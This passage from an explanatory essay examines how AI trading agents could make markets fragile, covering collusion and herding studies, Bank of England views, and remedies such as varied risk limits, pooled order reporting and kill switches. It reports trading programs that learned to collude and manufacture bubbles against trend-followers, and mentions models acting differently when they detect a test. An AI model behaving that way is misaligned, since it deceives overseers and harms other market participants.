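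When prices were very noisy, the programs made similar profits by mistake. If a bold trade happened to lose money, the program gave it a low value in its table, rarely tried it again, and never learned that it was usually profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) note in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, an earlier version of this study, that this kind of collusion works only if the speculators use equally naive algorithms.

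The second study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), let the programs plan, meaning they could anticipate how today's trades would affect later prices. It also added trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and other traders with only a limited ability to correct mispricing. The speculators learned to create bubbles and profit from them.

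Suppose good news raises the true value of a share from $100 to $110. Speculators buy enough to push the price to $115. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which takes it to $120. The speculators then sell to them as the price falls back to $110. After bad news, the speculators can do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying back.

This is harder than ordinary collusion. Once the price reaches $120, every speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, so a plan that suited everyone at the beginning may fail. And if one speculator breaks the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have difficulty punishing it. The programs nevertheless learned more elaborate versions of the price-based punishments from the first study. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that made the market much more fragile.

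The speculators sell at the same time because each has learned that this is profitable, not because of a shared error or risk rule. In this respect they resemble Pedersen's healthy trader, who profits by selling alongside someone in trouble. The trend-followers, however, lose money because they all react to prices in the same predictable way. *Machine Spirits* likewise reports that LLM agents that profited among trend-followers could increase volatility. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* brought Dou and Goldstein's work to a wider audience in October 2026.

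Goldstein argues that experiments on AI programs apply to the real world more readily than experiments on people, because programs don't know whether they are in a laboratory. But the larger uncertainty is whether the simulated market is realistic. The programs learned by repeating the same kind of trade against trend-followers whose behavior never changed. Real trend-followers would lose money and might stop, and other speculators might join the scheme or trade against it.

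### Why the results differ

| Study | What led agents to trade together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, accurate information | The same response to mispricing | Prices moved closer to true value |
| Ross and colleagues, misleading commentary | The same false information | Prices moved much further from true value |
| Hansen and Lee | Copying other investors | LLMs copied less than people did |
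| Anand and colleagues | Fear that others would withdraw | Q-learning investors withdrew too often, while LLMs were less coordinated |
| Kohli | Risk rules that responded to the same market moves | Sudden selling across the market, whatever the number of providers |
| Dou and colleagues | Planning to profit from trend-followers | Bubbles followed by crashes |

Some of the apparent disagreements come from differences in what the agents knew. Hansen and Lee gave their agents different private hints, while Ross and colleagues gave all of theirs the same commentary. Agents that rely on their own information act differently from one another in the first case, which can calm a market, but act alike in the second, which can destabilise it.

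The other main difference is the reason for selling. Ross and colleagues and Kohli both conclude that using models from more providers won't solve the main problem. Ross and colleagues cite the similarity between capable models from different companies. In Kohli's market, the models' opinions matter little because risk rules cause most of the selling, so the selling would remain even if the models had nothing in common.

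Kohli's agents don't borrow either, and they can't bet against stocks. As in the ten-fund example, Kohli estimated how much further selling each dollar of selling caused. Even when every agent used the risk rules, price impact was proportional to order size and agents managed 20% of the market, the estimate was only $0.06, compared with a rough estimate of $0.55 for August 2007. Yet extreme selling in that version of the simulation reached 10.5%. Agents with similar rules can cause a large fall by reacting to the same outside shock, with almost no spiral.

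The simulated agents could still start a spiral among other investors who do borrow. Kohli's model covers these investors only through its formula for price impact, so they never receive a margin call. In 1% of cases in the main version, the agents' trades moved a stock by more than 3.3% relative to the market over five days. Most stocks moved much less, and a market-neutral fund with many holdings would lose that much only if nearly all of them moved against it. But suppose the fund's holdings resembled what the agents were selling, and its whole portfolio lost a quarter as much, about 0.8%. At 8:1 leverage, the fund would lose about 6.6% of its capital and have to close positions worth more than half of that capital to return to 8:1. Its sales would then add to the agents' sales, even if it used no AI.

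## How far the comparison with 2007 holds, and what regulators propose, 2024 to 2026

Regulators are working on these risks while AI agents still control little of the financial system's money. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for dangers to the system as a whole. In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, committee member and former trader Jonathan Hall described two imaginary trading programs, Val and Flo (Hall, 2024). Val estimates what assets are worth and trades on the gap between that value and the price. Flo predicts what other traders will have to do and trades before they do. Hall feared that programs like Val would become too alike, and that programs like Flo would learn to make crashes worse. Val resembles the quantitative funds of 2007, and Flo resembles Pedersen's healthy trader, who sells because someone else must.

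Hall was speaking for himself, about systems that did not exist yet. Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. By March 2026 the FPC expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected an accusation from members of parliament that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), she wrote in a letter that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding.

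According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 found that 80% of the firms that answered it in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of firms and had conditional autonomy at 22%, but only 2% of firms gave any agent broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents move.

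### Shared reasoning instead of shared holdings

Hall argues that AI traders will become alike. No human trader can absorb all the available information, so each looks at part of it and interprets that part in their own way. The resulting variety makes the market more resilient, and AI traders with fewer limits would reduce it. Money would also move to the best-performing programs, and people would leave the business, as they did when machines became faster at trading on US employment figures. Once the industry had settled on the best way to build such a program, nobody would have a financial reason to pay for a different one.

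The crowding of 2007 weakens one part of Hall's case, because human limits did not stop the quantitative funds from taking similar positions, even though their managers worked separately and in secret.

By August 2007, the funds were alike mainly in their positions, which they had built up over months. Agents built on one foundation model share the model that chooses their positions. Two agents with no holdings in common in the morning could read the same announcement and own the same stocks by the afternoon, so a survey of last month's holdings could miss the crowding completely. The danger also depends on what the agents already own, because if the shared model prompts them to sell a stock that few of them hold, they have little to sell.

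For now, firms use AI in a way that is closer to 2007 than to Hall's imaginary traders. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that firms used deep learning to look for trading signals and then put them into simpler, more predictable programs. This makes each program easier to control, but it doesn't stop many research tools from finding the same signals. If they do, the result would be a crowded trade like the one in 2007, with people still in charge of the selling.

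Hall accepts that programs trained on different data, with different settings and time horizons, might be as varied as people. His intuition is that AI could make markets more diverse at first and less so later. He also assumes that firms will set a model's temperature, or randomness, close to zero. In Begin and colleagues' tests, copies of a model erred together more often at lower temperatures. Some of the uniformity that Hall expects would therefore come from a setting that firms can change, though raising it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

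Other researchers expect AI traders to herd less than people. In Hansen and Lee's experiments, LLMs seldom copied other investors. But Hall is worried about traders who reach the same conclusion independently. Nobody yet has evidence of how similar the agents' trades are when a market is under stress, which would settle the matter.

### Testing many agents together

The obvious proposal is to collect that evidence before a crisis. The closest thing to a current test is Project Logos, in which the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank put LLM-based portfolio managers into simulated markets. Breeden says the aim is to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

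A regulator could go further and give the same invented scenarios to the agents that firms actually use. It wouldn't need to compare them pair by pair. If N agents place orders of similar size and the average correlation between them is r, then

variance of the total order ÷ sum of the variances of the individual orders = 1 + (N − 1) × r

Dividing N by this result gives the effective number of independent agents. Using the total also makes the test more precise. With 100 unrelated scenarios, the error in a correlation between two agents is about 0.1, so a true value of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The same scenarios would estimate the average correlation among 100 agents to within about 0.015.

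Like Ross and colleagues, the tester first has to subtract the sensible response to each scenario. This requires knowing the asset's true value, so it works only with invented scenarios. Qiu and Han's theory is a reason to make some of these scenarios stressful. Hall wants testers to search for scenarios that cause trouble, because a neural network may respond smoothly to a hundred situations and wildly to the next.

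Test results could also go out of date. Hall points out that a program that keeps learning can forget its earlier training or change in response to other programs, so testing has to continue after it starts trading. Breeden (2024), in *Engaging with the machine*, likewise singled out generative AI models for their ability to learn and evolve by themselves. In her 2026 speech she cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. An agent that trades carefully only when it detects signs of a test would look safer in these measurements than it is.

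No single firm can fail even a perfect test, because every agent might be well designed and accurate, and the problem would lie in their combination. Existing guidance mostly concerns firms individually. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. A firm could follow such practices and still be one of a thousand that sell on the same afternoon. Business Quarter's account of the FPC's November 2026 assessment makes the same point about agents that work exactly as intended.

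According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall thinks markets would need a mix of trading models to counter uniformity. If Ross and colleagues are right, using different providers would do little to create that mix. Firms could instead vary the data, time horizons and instructions they give to the same model, which would be cheaper for them than giving up the best one.

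### Borrowing and forced sales

In the next stage, traders borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall recognised this from his own career. He became a trader in the mid-1990s, when funds and banks were hiring mathematicians to imitate Long-Term Capital Management, and saw that fund nearly collapse in 1998. Khandani and Lo's leverage calculation for the years up to 2007 describes the same process.

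A fund and its lenders decide how much it borrows, whether a person or a model chooses its stocks. Limits on borrowing therefore carry over from 2007 almost unchanged, and a regulator could apply them without understanding the model.

Borrowing still amplified market losses on several occasions in autumn 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in the government bonds of several countries. Information from market participants suggested that these funds had added to the fall in French bonds by cutting their positions. Some hedge funds also added to a fall in AI-related shares by cutting their positions after the US midterm elections. The damage did not spread far in either case, and the committee does not attribute the selling to AI agents.

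The committee's third example, from South Korea, involves selling driven purely by a rule. A leveraged exchange-traded fund promises investors a multiple of the market's daily return. Suppose a fund promises twice the return and has $100 million of investors' money, so it holds $200 million of shares. If the market falls 5%, the fund loses $10 million, leaving $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of shares. To keep its promise for the next day, it must sell $10 million of those shares. Every fund of this type sells on the same day. Their managers need no opinion about any company, so a test of how similar their judgements are would not detect this shared selling.

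### Risk rules that differ

If the danger is that many agents reach their limits together, firms could set the limits at different levels. Kohli's simulations, in which different settings roughly halved extreme selling, are the best evidence for this remedy so far.

Ten agents each hold $1 billion of shares, and each sells everything once the market has fallen by a set limit. Each sale lowers the market by another half a percentage point. In one version every agent's limit is 5%, and in the other the limits range from 5% to 14%, one percentage point apart.

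| First fall in the market | Total fall, all limits at 5% | Total fall, limits from 5% to 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 7% | 12% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% |

After a 5% fall, only the most cautious of the ten varied agents sells, and its sale doesn't lower the price enough to reach the next limit. After a 10% fall, six sell at once, and their sales set off the other four. Varying the limits also helps only if the gaps between them are wider than the price impact of each sale. If every sale lowered the market by one percentage point, a first fall of 5% would set off all ten agents one after another, and the total fall would be 15% with or without varied limits.

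To encourage firms to set different stop-loss limits, regulators would have to act against one of their own habits. Hall warns that similar stop-loss practices can make traders sell together, and he also wants every trading program to have tightly monitored risk and stop-loss limits. Both make sense, but a supervisor who asks every firm for a strict limit, and judges it by the same risk measure, will tend to produce similar limits. It is also unclear which firm should have the loosest limit, since that firm takes the largest loss before it sells and most of the benefit goes to others. A regulator could assign limits at random within a safe range, though firms would probably object to an arbitrary disadvantage.

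### Counting the crowd

In 2007 no manager could find out how many others held the same positions, and a register of their models would have been impossible because the models were secret. Regulators may soon be able to measure a related kind of overlap. From 18 March 2027, UK financial firms will have to report the outside suppliers they materially depend on, and the FPC hopes this will show where many firms rely on the same one.

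Firms that share a supplier may use its models for very different things, and two firms with different suppliers may still end up with the same trades. Agents sometimes pass their research to sub-agents that run on another company's model, and a firm may not think to report this. Firms can also run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. The UK also has a regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee says this regime would only partially address some of the risks from advanced AI.

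Combined orders are more informative than supplier lists, at least in Kohli's simulated markets. Firms don't want to reveal their orders, and their clients have a right to privacy, but a regulator can learn the total without seeing each firm's figure. Each pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel out in the total.

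| Firm | True figure | Secret numbers | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +70, +15 | 125 |
| B | 25 | −70, +33 | −12 |
| C | −10 | −15, −33 | −58 |
| Total | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the total is correct. Real systems would draw them from such a large range that a single report would reveal nothing about the firm that sent it.

Regulators would learn most by asking each firm how much its agents would sell if the market fell by 10%. Before the market opened on the Monday of the October 1987 crash, adding up such answers would have shown how much portfolio insurers still had to sell. Firms know the answer for a fixed rule, but they would have to estimate it by experiment for an agent whose model decides when to sell.

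The method has practical weaknesses. If firm C's systems fail and it sends nothing, the other two reports add up to 113, which is meaningless. The system therefore needs a backup that can remove the missing firm's secret numbers, especially since firms are most likely to stop reporting when they are in trouble. With only two or three firms in the pool, each can subtract its own figure from the total and guess the rest. The total also leaves out leverage unless the regulator pools that separately. And if the regulator published a large figure for planned sales, some traders would sell first, so it might have to withhold the most important numbers.

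### Speed, and the people in charge

The quant quake lasted several days, so managers could meet and lenders could make calls overnight. Agents that read the same news can act within seconds. Hall points to flash crashes, in which high-frequency trading firms sell in a self-reinforcing wave and prices collapse within minutes. These firms usually hold small positions, and he worries that the same behaviour will spread to programs that hold much larger ones.

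Slower trading is the natural remedy, and spreading sales over several days reduced extreme selling in Kohli's simulations. Breeden also raises the possibility of guardrails, such as switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models were causing a meltdown. Existing market-wide trading halts respond to falls in an index, so they would not have helped on 7 and 8 August 2007, when the index rose. A guardrail for agents would need a different trigger, perhaps many accounts trading in the same direction.

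People probably played a part at every stage of the quant quake. Cautious managers may have started it, frightened ones like Simons made it worse, and stock-pickers helped to end it. AI agents might never feel fear, but they could easily follow instructions written by a frightened person.

Hall wants a human manager to be responsible for every trading program and able to stop it with a kill switch. The events of 2007 suggest that the decision to use it should not be left until a crisis. If fifty managers watch similar programs lose money on the same morning, they may all use the switch within the hour. Stopping a program is harmless if it only halts one firm's new purchases, but if it closes the program's positions, the switch becomes another shared selling rule, which tests of the programs themselves would not detect.

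The manager may also find it very hard to tell whether a trading program has made an error or noticed something real. In a well-known 2014 experiment, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in a way no person could see, and a neural network confidently labelled it a gibbon. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could turn a trading program's signal from "buy" to "strong sell" in the same way. Simons faced similar uncertainty in 2007, if Dewey's account of Medallion's losses is right.

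Breeden doubts that people can approve every action an agent takes. Firms therefore have to make more of the decisions before trading starts, such as how much an agent may sell in an hour and whether its stop button closes positions or only freezes them. She and Hall also suggest building public rules into the agents' objectives. For Flo, Hall is thinking of the method Anthropic described in 2022, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Those principles could come from regulators' rule books.

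This could discourage an agent from deliberately worsening a crash, which market-abuse rules already forbid human traders to do. It would help less when agents crowd into the same trades by accident. Selling after a loss breaks no rule, and an agent that cared about financial stability would still not know how many others were about to sell. Hall adds that tests would have to show that the agent values compliance itself, rather than avoiding getting caught. In its November record, the FPC expects the risk of agents departing from their developers' intentions to increase as agents take on more complex tasks with less human involvement.

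### Who is left to buy

The Friday rebound in 2007 needed buyers who were not in the same position as the sellers. If the same models managed most of the money, such buyers could be scarce.

Shared models would not always keep buyers away. If the agents correctly saw that forced sales had made a stock cheap, those with cash would all want to buy it, and the price might recover in minutes instead of days. Buyers would be scarce if the agents shared the mistake that caused the selling, or if they agreed that the stock was cheap but had reached their own limits.

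AI agents could cause a market to lose buyers in a way that had no close equivalent in 2007. The FPC notes that recent failures at Google Cloud and Microsoft each affected many firms at once. If the market makers in a stock all relied on a model from one provider, a fault there could remove them within seconds, for reasons unrelated to the stock. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall returned to the subject in a November 2026 speech, warning that AI agents could threaten liquidity provision, collude and amplify volatility. Using several providers would help, because agents from different providers are unlikely to go offline at the same moment, even if they are equally likely to misjudge a stock.

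Another remedy is to keep capital ready to buy. In the ten-fund example, each round of selling in the thin market was 1.44 times the last. Suppose standby buyers take on half of every position the funds close, without demanding a discount. The ratio falls to 0.72, and the selling dies out after the funds have closed at most $29 billion of positions. To hold their share, about $14 billion, at a cautious leverage ratio of 2:1, the standby buyers need $7 billion of capital, compared with $10 billion in all ten funds together. Real buyers would want a discount, so prices would fall further and the rescue would be less complete.

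That is a great deal of money to keep idle for a week that may come once in ten years. The buyers could invest it in the meantime, but only in assets they could sell easily while everyone else was selling too. They would also need a reason to believe the price was wrong when the popular models implied it was right, so a standby fund run by the same model as the sellers might have the money but not buy.

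Banks already have a version of this arrangement. The FPC makes them hold extra capital in normal times, currently 2% of their UK lending weighted by risk, and can lower the requirement in a downturn so that they keep lending. Yet the committee has found that banks hold more capital than the rules require, partly because obstacles discourage them from using their buffers. It now wants a single buffer that they could use without automatic restrictions on payments such as dividends. A standby fund for markets could also go unused if its managers expected trouble for spending the money.

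A central bank can always find the money to intervene. Hall mentions that the Bank of England bought UK government bonds during a wave of forced sales in the autumn of 2022. But a central bank has much less reason to buy the shares a market-neutral fund holds, and traders who expected it to would have a reason to borrow more.

### Agents in a bank scare

Business Quarter reports that the FPC said in its November assessment that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits as well as investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. Deposits could move faster even if no agent traded anything. For example, a customer might tell an agent to keep their savings safe and earn the best interest, and let it move the money.

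| August 2007 | Agents in a bank scare |
|---|---|
| Funds hold the same stocks | Customers keep deposits at the same bank |
| A risk rule or margin call makes a fund sell | An instruction makes an agent move the money, for instance if the bank's share price falls 20% |
| Selling lowers prices for the remaining holders | Withdrawals make the bank sell assets at a loss, which weakens it for the remaining depositors |
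| Bargain-hunters buy and prices rebound | Emergency loans or a guarantee stop the withdrawals |

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash and $90 billion in loans and bonds, funded by $92 billion of customer deposits and $8 billion of its own capital. It can pay the first $10 billion of withdrawals from cash. After that it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, at 80 cents on the dollar, so every further $4 billion of withdrawals costs it $1 billion. Its capital is gone once customers have withdrawn $42 billion, a little under half of the deposits.

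Suppose agents with similar instructions manage a quarter of the bank's deposits. After a bad headline, they move $23 billion, and the bank loses $3.25 billion, about 40% of its capital, on the assets it sells to cover the withdrawals. Even if the headline was false, customers who had ignored it now have a good reason to leave. As in the ten-fund example, losses from the first sale cause the next one.

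A bank run is worse than the quant quake in one respect. Someone who sells a falling stock gets less for it, and at some point the low price attracts buyers. Depositors who withdraw early get their full balance, so there is no low price to draw money back. Holding on paid off in August 2007, but depositors who stay at a failing bank may lose whatever insurance doesn't cover.

Time therefore matters more here than variety in the agents' opinions. A sound bank can usually borrow from the central bank against its loans instead of selling them cheaply, but the central bank needs time to check what the loans are worth. The bank in the example may not have to sell anything if the $23 billion leaves over two weeks, but it may have no time to ask for a loan if the money leaves in ten minutes. Limiting how much an agent can move in a day would help, as would having agents act on different triggers,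 although a bank that announced new limits during a scare might make it worse.

Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. Business Quarter discusses these restrictions alongside unsettled questions about who is liable when an automated payment goes wrong, so they were probably not meant to slow a bank run. Banks will also need to check which system ordered a transfer, for whom and with what authority. These checks could slow withdrawals during a run, but they would also delay customers who urgently needed their money.

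Deposit insurance removes the reason to run for customers below its limit, and AI agents could make it more effective. An agent that spread a client's savings across several banks in advance, keeping each account within the insured amount, would have no need to react to a scare. But an agent told to chase the highest interest rate could make it easy for banks to lose even insured deposits when there is no scare. The kind of AI may matter too, as it did in Anand and colleagues' simulated mutual fund.
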